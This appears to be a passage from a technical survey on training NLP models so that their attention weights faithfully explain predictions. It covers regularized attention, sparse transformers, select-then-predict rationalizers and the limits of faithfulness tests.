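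The attention became slightly less sparse, with its normalized entropy rising from 0.23 to 0.27 for Czech. A model trained for low attention entropy reached 0.11, but the share of its content words that changed in all three tests fell from 78% to 73%.

Faithfulness improved most for function words, which may not always be desirable. If a translation already contains "of", the model can reasonably guess "course" from the English alone. The new loss discourages such guesses and makes the model rely more on the source. The attention map therefore becomes more accurate because the model translates differently. Moradi and colleagues note that one could leave function words out of the loss.

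### A loss for each criterion

*IvRA* (Interpretability via Regularized Attention; Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) applies the idea to transformers and to several scores. It first combines a transformer's many attention heads into one map, r, which gives each word a share of the total. Learned coefficients determine how much each layer, each head and each entry of the vectors behind the attention scores contributes to r. Training then adds one or more of four losses to the usual loss.

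Two of them come from the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of DeYoung and colleagues, with the words that have the highest shares in r as the rationale. If p, p₋ and p₊ are the probabilities of the predicted label for the full text, the text without these top words and the top words alone, the losses are

L_comp = max(0, 1 + log p₋ − log p)

L_suff = max(0, 0.1 + log p − log p₊)

For the review from the earlier example, p is 0.90, p₋ is 0.55 and p₊ is 0.85. L_comp is therefore 0.51, and it would reach zero if p₋ fell to 0.33. L_suff is 0.16, and it falls as the model grows more confident from the top words alone.

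The third criterion, simulatability, is how often a second model, the student, correctly predicts the main model's decisions. The student trains on a limited number of the main model's predictions and attention maps, but is tested without the maps. After each of the student's training steps, the main model's attention parameters move in the direction that would have helped the student more.

Consistency means that similar texts should have similar maps. The loss for two texts i and j is the KL divergence between their maps divided by the distance between their average hidden states, so it penalizes differences between maps most when the model represents the texts similarly. As written, the formula compares maps position by position, so it compares the attention on the fifth word of one text with the attention on the fifth word of the other, whatever those words are.

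The next table gives scores for ELECTRA, a transformer, with sparsemax normalizing the maps. It compares last-layer attention with an IvRA model trained for the criterion being scored. Lower is better for sufficiency, and higher is better for the rest. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset.

| Trained for | Score, IMDB | Score, SNLI | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
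| No criterion | – | – | 95.4 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| Simulatability | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.91 → 0.94 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.12 → 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.36 | 93.1 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| Sufficiency | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.68 → 0.22 | 95.2 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Consistency | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.14 → 0.36 | 87.6 | 84.7 | 79.5 |
| All four | – | – | 91.8 | 88.5 | 83.1 |

Training for sufficiency greatly improved the sufficiency score and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Training for consistency lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 10.4 points. Xie and colleagues point out that making similar texts have similar maps does not directly help the model find the right label. Some of the gains are uncertain, such as the comprehensiveness of 0.27 on IMDB, which has a standard error of 0.11 over five runs.

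### When the test becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly inflated a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or its explanations for ordinary texts. This was possible because texts with words removed look different from ordinary ones, and a model can respond to that difference.

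A model can get good comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores that don't depend on its attention map. Suppose a model makes the same predictions as before on complete reviews, but returns a probability of 0.50 whenever words are missing from the middle of sentences. If it gives a full review a probability of 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.40 for any rationale, including a random one. If it is also very confident about texts of only a few words, its sufficiency score will be excellent too.

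IvRA's comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses train the model on this kind of shortened text. Picking the top words is a yes-or-no choice with no useful gradient, and the paper's equations don't specify how training gets around this. If the gradient acts only on the probabilities for the shortened texts, the loss changes how the model responds to missing words, not which words the map ranks highest. One could check this by deleting random words from the trained model's input. If its confidence dropped as much as it does when the top-ranked words are deleted, the higher score would not be evidence of a more faithful map.

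The best check would be a faithfulness test that played no part in training. Xie and colleagues come close, because they measured all four criteria on models trained for different combinations of them. Models trained for several criteria did worse on each than a model trained for that one alone, and consistency conflicted most with the others. But the baseline in these comparisons is the model trained for a single criterion, so they don't show whether training for sufficiency, for example, makes a model's attention map more comprehensive than ordinary attention.

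The remaining outside test in the IvRA study measures plausibility. It uses film reviews in which people marked words, and the score is the chance that a map ranks a marked word above an unmarked one. Attention averaged over all layers scored 0.68. The score was 0.78 after training for simulatability, 0.72 after training for sufficiency and only 0.62 after training for comprehensiveness. Xie and colleagues list their reliance on existing scores as a limitation.

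The translation study has better evidence, since some of its models were trained on one alteration and tested on the other two. Training on shuffling alone raised the share of function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%, and under removal from 46% to 74%. This would be hard to explain if the model had only learned to recognize shuffled weights.

Training on equal weights carried over less well. In the removal test, the share of content words that changed rose only from 83% to 84% for Czech and stayed at 81% for German. Equal weights always produce the plain average of the hidden states, and the decoder may have partly learned to recognize that average. None of the three tests would detect swapped hidden states like those in "awful plot", and Moradi and colleagues did not delete source words to rule out such swaps.

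### A target from keyword extraction

An automatic target need not come from a faithfulness test. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras use TextRank, a keyword extractor that knows nothing about the labels. It links words that occur close together in a text and gives each word the score

σₜ = (1 − d) + d Σₛ σₛ / nₛ

The sum runs over the words linked to word t, nₛ is the number of links that word s has, and d is 0.85. A word scores highly if it has links to other high-scoring words. After scaling the scores to add up to 1, training adds the loss

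λ Σₜ αₜ log(αₜ/σₜ)

where αₜ is the average attention weight in the transformer's last layer. This works like supervised attention with human rationales, except that the target costs nothing to produce. The hope was that attention to informative words would reduce the mixing of information between positions, though the experiments did not measure mixing.

The table compares ordinary and retrained transformers. The first two rows give the fraction of words removed before the decision flips, so lower is better.

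| | SST | AG News | Medical trials | Reading comprehension | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by attention | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.43 → 0.53 | 0.25 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.19 | 0.43 → 0.39 |
| Ranked by input-times-gradient | 0.65 → 0.61 | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.42 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| F1, full text | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.57 |
| F1, top words only | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.53 |

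After retraining, the attention ranking flipped decisions sooner on four of the five datasets, and F1 fell by at most two points. But the gradient-based ranking improved too, on all five, so the retrained models' decisions may simply be easier to flip, as with Task-Scaling.

Decision flips are not part of the loss, but they influenced the result through the choice of λ. According to its appendix, *Enjoy the Salience* uses the value of λ that required the fewest removals before a flip on development data. The final test used the same measure on different texts.

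The last row of the table reports the only test that influenced neither the loss nor the choice of λ. A new classifier is trained on only the 10% or 20% of words with the most attention, and its F1 measures how well those words predict the label. F1 improved clearly on SST and the tweets and hardly changed elsewhere. Like the guessing game of Treviso and Martins, this test measures whether another model can use the words, not whether the original model did.

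### Rewarding an unchanged prediction

Some researchers train for the opposite of what Moradi and colleagues wanted. They alter the attention slightly and reward the model for making the same prediction as before. They argue that an explanation should not depend on noise, such as the random starting values used in training or replacing a word with a synonym.

Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, alter the scores uₜ before the softmax. At each training step they find the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest and add a vector r of length ε in that direction:

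r = ε g / ‖g‖, where g = ∂L/∂u

The model then has to predict the correct label with both the original and the altered scores. A second version builds the change from the differences between the words' scores, which makes it more effective when a model attends to all the words about equally.

A model can learn to withstand such changes by making its attention sharper. If two words' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring word gets a weight of 0.88, and shrinking the gap by 1 lowers this to 0.73. If the scores differ by 6, the same change lowers the weight only from 0.998 to 0.993. The model can also make its hidden states so similar that the weights don't matter, as in the blended model of "a dull film". Either solution can lower the training loss, but only the sharper attention could explain the prediction.

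Kitada and Iyatomi therefore needed a separate test, and used the Pearson correlation between attention and gradient attributions. The table shows results for bidirectional LSTMs, with the F1 or accuracy in percent followed by this correlation in brackets.

| | SST | IMDB | SNLI | bAbI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 (0.65) | 88.8 (0.79) | 78.6 (0.76) | 45.1 (0.46) |
| Random changes | 81.9 (0.53) | 89.8 (0.63) | 79.2 (0.57) | 80.6 (0.58) |
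| Adversarial changes | 81.7 (0.85) | 90.0 (0.82) | 79.2 (0.79) | 82.3 (0.63) |
| Adversarial, from score differences | 82.2 (0.88) | 90.2 (0.86) | 79.3 (0.82) | 85.4 (0.71) |

Random changes to the attention scores improved performance almost as much as adversarial ones, but on most datasets they lowered the correlation between attention and gradients, so robustness alone evidently does not make attention reflect the importance of words. The adversarial version based on score differences had the highest correlation on all ten datasets, and its heat maps concentrated on fewer words than the ordinary model's.

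*Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) replaced the correct label in the second loss with the model's own prediction, so training could also use unlabeled texts. With this extra data, F1 rose to 83.2 on SST and 92.6 on IMDB, and the correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.88. How much the correlation improved on SST is unclear, because the ordinary model has the same F1 in both papers but a correlation of 0.652 in the first and 0.852 in the second. The 0.852 may be a copying error, since it is also the figure for adversarial changes.

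Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, alter the attention weights themselves. SEAT, which stands for Stable and Explainable Attention, replaces a trained model's weights w with new weights w̃ by minimizing a sum of three terms:

D(ŷ(w̃), ŷ(w)) + λ₁ max D(ŷ(w̃), ŷ(w̃ + δ)) + λ₂ L_top

D measures the difference between two predictions. The first term keeps the prediction close to the original. The second penalizes the largest effect that any small change δ can have on the prediction. L_top keeps the highest weights on roughly the same words as before, to preserve what Hu and colleagues call the explainability of ordinary attention. This assumes that the original ranking was a good explanation, which is the point in dispute.

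The stability term is a poor guide to faithfulness. In the "a dull film" example, a change δ of length 0.1 can move the logit by at most 0.35 in the blended model and 0.33 in the separated one. The term therefore hardly distinguishes the two models, though the permutation test does.

SEAT lowered BERT's F1 slightly on three of four tasks, from 0.912 to 0.907 on SST, from 0.845 to 0.841 on another set of film reviews and from 0.721 to 0.713 on emotion recognition. On hate speech, it raised F1 from 0.493 to 0.545. Replacing a word with a synonym changed both the prediction and the attention weights much less than before, which was the aim of the training.

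Hu and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are not in the loss and so provide evidence from outside the training target. With BERT on SST, comprehensiveness rose from 0.003 to 0.497 and sufficiency improved from 0.310 to zero. Both improved for every encoder and dataset in the main comparison, but the numbers are hard to interpret. With a recurrent encoder, comprehensiveness on SST is 5.7 before the change and 6.0 after it, although a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. The scores must be on some other scale, so they can't be compared with those for IvRA.

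## Do the changes carry over to transformers?

The changes mostly do not carry over to transformers in their original form. The repairs for LSTM classifiers were designed for models whose prediction depends on a single weighted sum of hidden states. A transformer computes thousands of such sums, one for every position, head and layer, and also has connections that bypass them.

Recent work on transformers has mostly taken two other approaches. Some researchers train the model to work without most of its connections, which makes it easier to see how information moves through the model. Others remove words before the classifier reads the text. This guarantees that the classifier used only the remaining words, but it doesn't explain why those words were selected.

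### One attention layer and many

Each layer of a transformer updates the hidden state at every position. Leaving out some normalization, its attention step is

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + Σ_heads Σₜ αᵢₜ V hₜ

where αᵢₜ is the weight that position i gives to position t. Every head has its own weights and its own matrix V, which determines what the head copies. An MLP then processes each position separately and adds its own result.

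The first hᵢ in the formula is the residual connection, which carries the old hidden state forward regardless of the attention weights. Suppose this part contributes 4 to the logit of the predicted label, and the last layer's attention contributes between −0.2 and 0.2, depending on its weights. However those weights are shuffled, the label's probability stays between 0.978 and 0.985. The model would fail the permutation test even if its hidden states were perfectly distinct.

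Another problem with the conicity penalty is that it pushes the hidden states apart, but each head averages the vectors V hₜ, and V can map very different hidden states to similar vectors. Jukić and colleagues applied the penalty to a small transformer but did not test its attention weights.

Tying keeps each hidden state close to its own word's embedding, but a transformer's layers build up a representation of the context in those states, so tying would undo much of what the layers do. It conflicts directly with training a language model to predict the next word. After "the cat", the final hidden state over "cat" has to predict something like "sat", so it can't simply represent "cat".

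Tutek and Šnajder's other proposal, the masked-word task, is already part of BERT's original training. That evidently wasn't enough to make attention faithful, since attention over BERT's hidden states still did poorly in Chrysostomou and Aletras's deletion tests.

Task-Scaling and supervised attention are easier to add to a transformer, but they usually act on its last layer. Ferreira and colleagues could change the attention in that layer without changing much else.

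### The importance of a word or the route of information

When a model has many layers, it is no longer obvious what a faithful attention weight should show. Suppose a transformer predicts "nurse" from the sentence "She cares for patients daily" because of the word "She". In the first layer, the position of "daily" gives 0.9 of its attention to "She" and copies the pronoun. In the second and last layer, the classification token gives 0.8 of its attention to the position of "daily", which now contains information copied from "She".

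The last layer's map is wrong as a measure of word importance, because it highlights "daily". But both weights correctly describe the route the information took, from "She" to "daily" and then to the classification token. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention in this second sense, to show how a model combines information from different tokens (words or pieces of words).

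Each meaning needs its own test. To check the importance of "She", we can replace it with "He" and run the model again. To check the route, we can leave the text unchanged, cut the connection from "She" to "daily" in the first layer, and see whether the prediction changes.

Multiplying the weights along the route does not reliably turn one meaning into the other. Attention rollout multiplies weights this way, usually counting the residual connection as half of each layer's output. Along this route, it would give "She" a share of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18 and "daily" a share of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20. "Daily" still gets the larger share because rollout does not account for what each head copies or what the classifier does with it.

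### Transformers with sparse attention

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, an early attempt to make the routes clearer, replaced softmax with entmax in translation models. Each of a model's 144 heads learned its own value of r, which determines how sparse entmax is. The entmax model scored 26.9 BLEU on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.0 for softmax, but it trained at about 75% of the speed.

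Many heads became denser early in training, and some of them later became very sparse. The final model had both dense and sparse heads, which suggests that forcing every head to be sparse may not be ideal. The heads also differed more from one another than in an ordinary transformer, and some had clearer roles. These results are evidence about how heads route information, but they don't show how important each word is.

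Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, went much further, and started from language models that had already finished their ordinary training. They put a gate on every attention connection. If qᵢ and kₜ are the vectors from which a head computes its score for positions i and t, the gate is

gᵢₜ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kₜ), and 0 otherwise

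and the head passes on Σₜ gᵢₜ αᵢₜ vₜ, where vₜ is the vector it copies from position t. Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the prediction loss L stays below a limit L_max:

max over λ, min over the model's parameters: (expected open gates) + λ(L − L_max)

If the loss rises above the limit, λ grows and training concentrates on prediction. If the loss is below the limit, λ shrinks and training closes more gates. Nobody has to choose the number of connections in advance.

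Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo (7 billion). Only 0.22% of GPT-2's attention connections and 0.44% of OLMo's stayed open. They allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2% and 4%. OLMo's results on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. Training took one week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo on a single GPU.

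These percentages still leave many attention weights to read. For a text of 64 tokens, GPT-2's 144 heads compute about 300,000 weights, and 0.22% of those is roughly 660. For a text of 512 tokens, 0.44% of the weights from OLMo's 1,024 heads is nearly 600,000.

A closed gate doesn't remove all of a word's influence either. The gates act after the softmax, so a word whose weight is zero on the map can still affect the other words' weights. Suppose qᵢ · kₜ is 8 for one position and −8 for 50 others, and the vectors have 64 entries. The first gate is almost certainly open and the others almost certainly closed. But attention divides the products by √64 = 8 before the softmax, so the open position gets a weight of only 0.129, and the closed gates set the rest to zero. Deleting one of the 50 other words would raise the open position's weight slightly, to 0.131.

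### Do sparse connections explain the model?

To test whether the routes had become simpler, Draye and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour. One task used sentences such as "While John and Emma were working at the office, John gave a pen to", where the next word should be "Emma". They compared each prompt with a version that has a different answer, and measured how much each head or connection contributed to the model's preference for the right answer. They kept the most important components, froze the rest, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of that preference.

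Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. To copy a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. This is fairly direct evidence about the routes information takes, because it comes from intervening on the connections. It doesn't show whether the attention weights rank the words of a text by importance.

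Retraining also changes the circuits. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 overlapped by about 40–50% with those in the original. Individual connections overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues regard this as a success, because they wanted training to reorganize the computation and not just remove unimportant connections. But it means that researchers can't simply use the sparse model's attention to explain why the original GPT-2 made a prediction.

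They also used cross-layer transcoders to trace how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is". These transcoders approximate the MLPs with features that each ideally represent one recognizable concept. In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the effect from the features for "large" to the answer "small". In the original model, it took more than forty. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known solution, that transcoders can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. A short path traced with transcoders may therefore leave out intermediate steps. The head and connection counts from the copying and naming tasks do not depend on transcoders.

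### Transformers with few parameters

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the learned parameters sparse, rather than the attention weights. The "weights" in the title are these parameters, which include the entries of V. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries kept, until only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore had only a few incoming and outgoing connections.

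They trained these models from scratch on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they used a pruning procedure to search for the smallest set of neurons and other units that could still do it when all other activations were replaced with their averages. These sets, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with a similar prediction loss. Removing a circuit's units from the full model made it much worse at the task.

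In the quotation-mark circuit, the attention map has a clear meaning. An MLP in the first layer computes two numbers at the opening mark, one that indicates that it is a quotation mark and one that differs between single and double marks. A later head uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The map shows where the head attended, and the few remaining parameters show why it attended there and what it copied.

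Another circuit shows that an attention map can reveal little without the parameters. To decide whether to close one or two brackets, the model uses a head that gives nearly equal attention to every token. This head is essential, but its heat map would show almost no pattern. The head averages a number that is high at opening brackets, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and other tokens as 0, two opening brackets give an average of 0.20 in a text of 10 tokens but 0.05 in a text of 40. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

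Weight-sparse models take much more computation than sparse attention does, needing 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of the strongest models, and had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. As a possible way around these limits, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed the ordinary model's prediction as expected. They describe these results as preliminary.

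A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits but found serious problems with the pruning. One task was to predict "he" or "she" after a clause with a name, such as "Rita". In the full model, a head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, which was small and easy to read, the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit could still solve the task because it had kept only values that are large at names and close to zero elsewhere.

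Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, with about 30 units compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. In the nonsense task, the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. These results are evidence against the pruning method, but not necessarily against training with few parameters. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises the same concern more generally, for both ordinary and weight-sparse models.

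Two further studies avoid some of these problems by examining smaller parts of a model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Descriptions of single neurons then predicted with 87% accuracy when those neurons would be active, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss. But their method does not change attention, so it does not make the attention weights easier to interpret.

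### Removing words before the classifier reads them

None of these models can guarantee that a particular word played no part in a prediction, but select-then-predict models can do so by withholding the word from the classifier.

In an early version, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together, one to select words and the other to predict the label from them. Selecting words has no useful gradient, so they used reinforcement learning, which made the results vary widely between runs and depend heavily on the training settings.

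Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided joint training with a method called FRESH. It has three steps:

1. A support model learns the task from full texts, and its attention weights or gradients give every word a score.
2. An extractor keeps the words with the highest scores, or the passage with the highest total, and discards the rest.
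3. A new classifier trains and makes predictions on the extracted words alone.

The scores do not have to explain the support model faithfully, because they are used only to choose which words to keep, and the new classifier cannot use any others. In the experiments, the scores were the classification token's attention in BERT's next-to-last layer, averaged over all heads.

The table gives F1 averaged over the labels when FRESH kept the highest-scoring words. "Joint training" is the method of Lei and colleagues, adapted to use BERT.

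| | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradient | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

How much performance drops depends on the text. FRESH with attention scores lost one point on film reviews, which average 728 words. It lost nine on SST, presumably because 20% of a 17-word sentence is only three or four words. Keeping a continuous passage instead of separate words helped on medical trials, where the best score was 0.68, and on reading comprehension, where it was 0.67.

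Jain and colleagues also asked people to predict the labels from the extracted passages. For film reviews, people were right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for random passages of the same length. For reading comprehension, the figures were 69% and 65%, so the extracted passages helped people only slightly more than random ones. The classifier, however, did almost as well with the extracted passages as with the full text.

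### The same principle in images

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the timing of the removal matters a lot in image classifiers. It uses vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them much like words. One transformer views the full image and marks the patches that seem to belong to the object. A second classifies the image from these patches only. It blocks attention to and from every other patch in all its layers by adding −∞ to the scores before the softmax.

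The table shows percent accuracy in recognizing 200 bird species, first in ordinary photographs and then in pictures with the birds on unusual backgrounds. A late mask removes the background after the network has processed the image, and an early mask removes it before.

| | Ordinary backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer without a mask | 91.6 | 68.4 |
| Late mask, from a model trained on outlines | 90.7 | 74.8 |
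| Early mask, from a model trained on outlines | 91.4 | 88.8 |
| Late mask, learned from labels | 88.8 | 76.8 |
| Early mask, learned from labels | 90.4 | 86.2 |

Even a good outline of the bird helped much less when the network applied it late, because the patches inside the outline already contained information about the background. Attention over an LSTM's hidden states has the same weakness. The early mask that Aniraj and colleagues learned from labels lowered scores by about one point on ordinary photographs and raised them by nearly 18 on photographs with unusual backgrounds. It also requires two passes through a transformer.

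When the mask was applied mattered more than whether it was strictly binary. In a version of the same system that divided the object into four parts, using soft masks instead of binary ones lowered accuracy on unusual backgrounds only from 86.1% to 85.7%.

### What the selection can give away

The guarantee covers only the model that makes the final prediction. The selector still reads the whole input, so its choice can depend on words that it leaves out.

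Suppose a selector reads the biography "She cares for patients daily" and passes only "patients" to a classifier. If the biography had begun with "He", the selector would have passed on "cares" instead. The classifier has learned to predict "nurse" from "patients" and "doctor" from "cares". The classifier used only "patients", but the system as a whole based its prediction on "She", which the explanation doesn't mention.

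Such a code needs only two different selections to distinguish two labels, and a selector that picks three words from a 17-word sentence has 680 to choose from. The explainer and layperson that Treviso and Martins trained together may have used a similar code. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) finds that a selector and a predictor can create a misleading link between the selected words and the label even when the dataset contains none.

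FRESH makes its models less likely to learn a code, because the classifier's errors aren't used to train the support model or the extractor. The selection can still influence the label, though. If the support model predicts "negative" for a review that calls a film "charming but dull" and gives "dull" the highest score, the classifier may receive "dull" without "charming". It will then probably predict "negative" too, and the explanation will omit the positive evidence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show why it selected a rationale or how the classifier uses the words in it.

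Aniraj and colleagues try to limit the problem by training the selector to find coherent parts that recur across images, such as a bird's head or wing. Without this requirement, and with a single region instead of four parts, accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell from 86.1% to 80.2%. People can also inspect the parts. In a task with cats and dogs, one part marked indoor furnishings, because most cats in the training images were indoors. Removing that part raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 78.8% to 81.7%.

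A useful check for text would be to change only words the selector left out, such as "She", and see whether the selection and the label change.

The two models are still hard to train well because the selector can't learn which words are useful until the predictor works, and the predictor can't learn until the selection is reasonable. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) addresses this by having small BERT models learn both their selections and their predictions from a larger one. That may improve accuracy, but the larger model's selections also need explaining.

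### The older objectives and large language models

None of these recent studies trains a large language model with a conicity penalty, tying or learned word weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares four ways of building interpretable models, including sparse attention and sparse parameters, but none of the LSTM-era objectives. So there is no direct evidence on whether those objectives would work in large language models.

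Later work pursues some of the same goals in other forms. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) aims to keep the most attended patches mostly the same when an image changes slightly, much as SEAT did for text. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models to be more faithful in the explanations they write, rather than in their attention weights. It uses an attribution method to estimate which word most influenced an answer, then trains the model on explanations built around that word. The quality of the training data therefore depends on the attribution method.

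## What do the tests prove about a changed model?

Most of the evidence that a change made attention faithful comes from running the same test on an ordinary model and a changed one. If the changed model scores better, researchers conclude that its attention explains its predictions better. That conclusion can be wrong if the test measures something other than how well the attention weights rank the words, or if the changed model reacts more strongly to any disturbance, whatever its weights are.

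### What each test can rule out

The permutation test can rule out attention as an explanation if shuffling the weights leaves the output almost unchanged. A large change shows only that the weights matter to the output, not that they rank the words correctly. Suppose a model gives the words of "a dull film" weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and their hidden states would each give logits of 0, −8 and 0 alone. The probability of "positive" is 0.04. If "a" and "dull" swap weights, it rises to 0.31, so the output depends on the weights. But the heat map shows "film" darkest, although its hidden state adds nothing to the logit.

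Erasing hidden states would expose this mistake, because erasing the one over "film" only makes the model more confident. Serrano and Smith regard their erasure test as a minimum requirement for attention, since it ignores the encoder and, as the "awful plot" example showed, gives no direct evidence about the input words. Ideally, the test would compare attention with the smallest set of hidden states whose removal flips the decision. But a 20-word text has over a million possible sets, so they compared attention with a few other rankings instead. Even if attention beats all of them, a much better ranking may exist.

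Deleting words changes the input itself, but deleting them one at a time (leave-one-out) misses overlapping evidence. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for the prediction, leave-one-out scores both as unimportant.

Tests of which explanations people prefer, or of how much explanations help them, measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These heat maps would help people make better decisions, because people would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but none of the maps would show what the model relied on.

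Conversely, words marked by people often score poorly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. In one Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one. Deleting that insult lowered the model's confidence by just 0.001, because the other remained.

### Are gradients a reliable standard?

Agreement with gradients is evidence of faithfulness only if the gradients are faithful. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tested this for bidirectional LSTMs with ordinary attention. They masked the 10% of words that an importance measure ranked highest, trained a new model on the masked texts, ranked the remaining words again, and masked another 10%. If the measure is faithful, performance should fall faster than when random words are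 masked.

In the table, 0 means no better than random masking, and 100 means that performance immediately drops to its level with every word masked.

| | SST | IMDB | SNLI | Anemia | Diabetes | bAbI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.7 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 66.5 | 75.4 |
| Gradient | 7.6 | 3.1 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 28.0 | 28.4 | −10.7 | 0.8 | 33.7 | 66.7 |
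| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.5 | −13.9 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 34.6 |

On SNLI, two of the gradient measures did worse than random. Mohankumar and colleagues' diversity LSTM agreed less with integrated gradients there than the ordinary LSTM did. If integrated gradients are this unreliable on SNLI, that drop, which looked like a failure, is weak evidence either way. On SST, integrated gradients did much better than attention, so closer agreement with them is more encouraging.

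Ordinary attention beat random masking on every dataset, though barely on the anemia records. So a change to the model or its training has to improve on weights that already contain some information about which words matter.

Retraining produces a new model at each step, so the scores describe a type of model rather than any one trained model. Masking can also reveal the label. Madsen and colleagues computed gradients for the correct label, so the procedure may mask "bad" in negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. The next model can then learn that "bad" signals a positive review, which makes a measure look less faithful than it is. Attention weights don't depend on the correct label in this way, so the comparison may favour them.

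### Why each model needs its own baseline

As with Task-Scaling, a changed model may flip its decisions after fewer deletions simply because it is more brittle. Suppose a review has 19 words and the ordinary model changes its decision only when one particular word is missing. Deleting words in random order takes 10 deletions on average to reach that word. Deleting them in order of attention weight, highest first, takes six.

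Now suppose training produces a brittle model that changes its decision if any one of four words is deleted. Deleting words in random order removes one of the four after 4 deletions on average. The highest-ranked of the four is also fourth in the brittle model's attention ranking. A sturdier changed model still depends on a single word, which is fourth in its own attention ranking.

| Deletions before a flip | Attention order | Random order | Best order | Share of possible gain |
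|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6 | 10 | 1 | 44% |
| Changed, brittle | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0% |
| Changed, sturdy | 4 | 10 | 1 | 67% |

The last column is (random − attention) / (random − best). Both changed models flip after four deletions instead of six, but only the sturdy model's attention ranking is better, while the brittle model's is no better than chance. Comparing both models with the ordinary model's random baseline of 10 would hide this difference.

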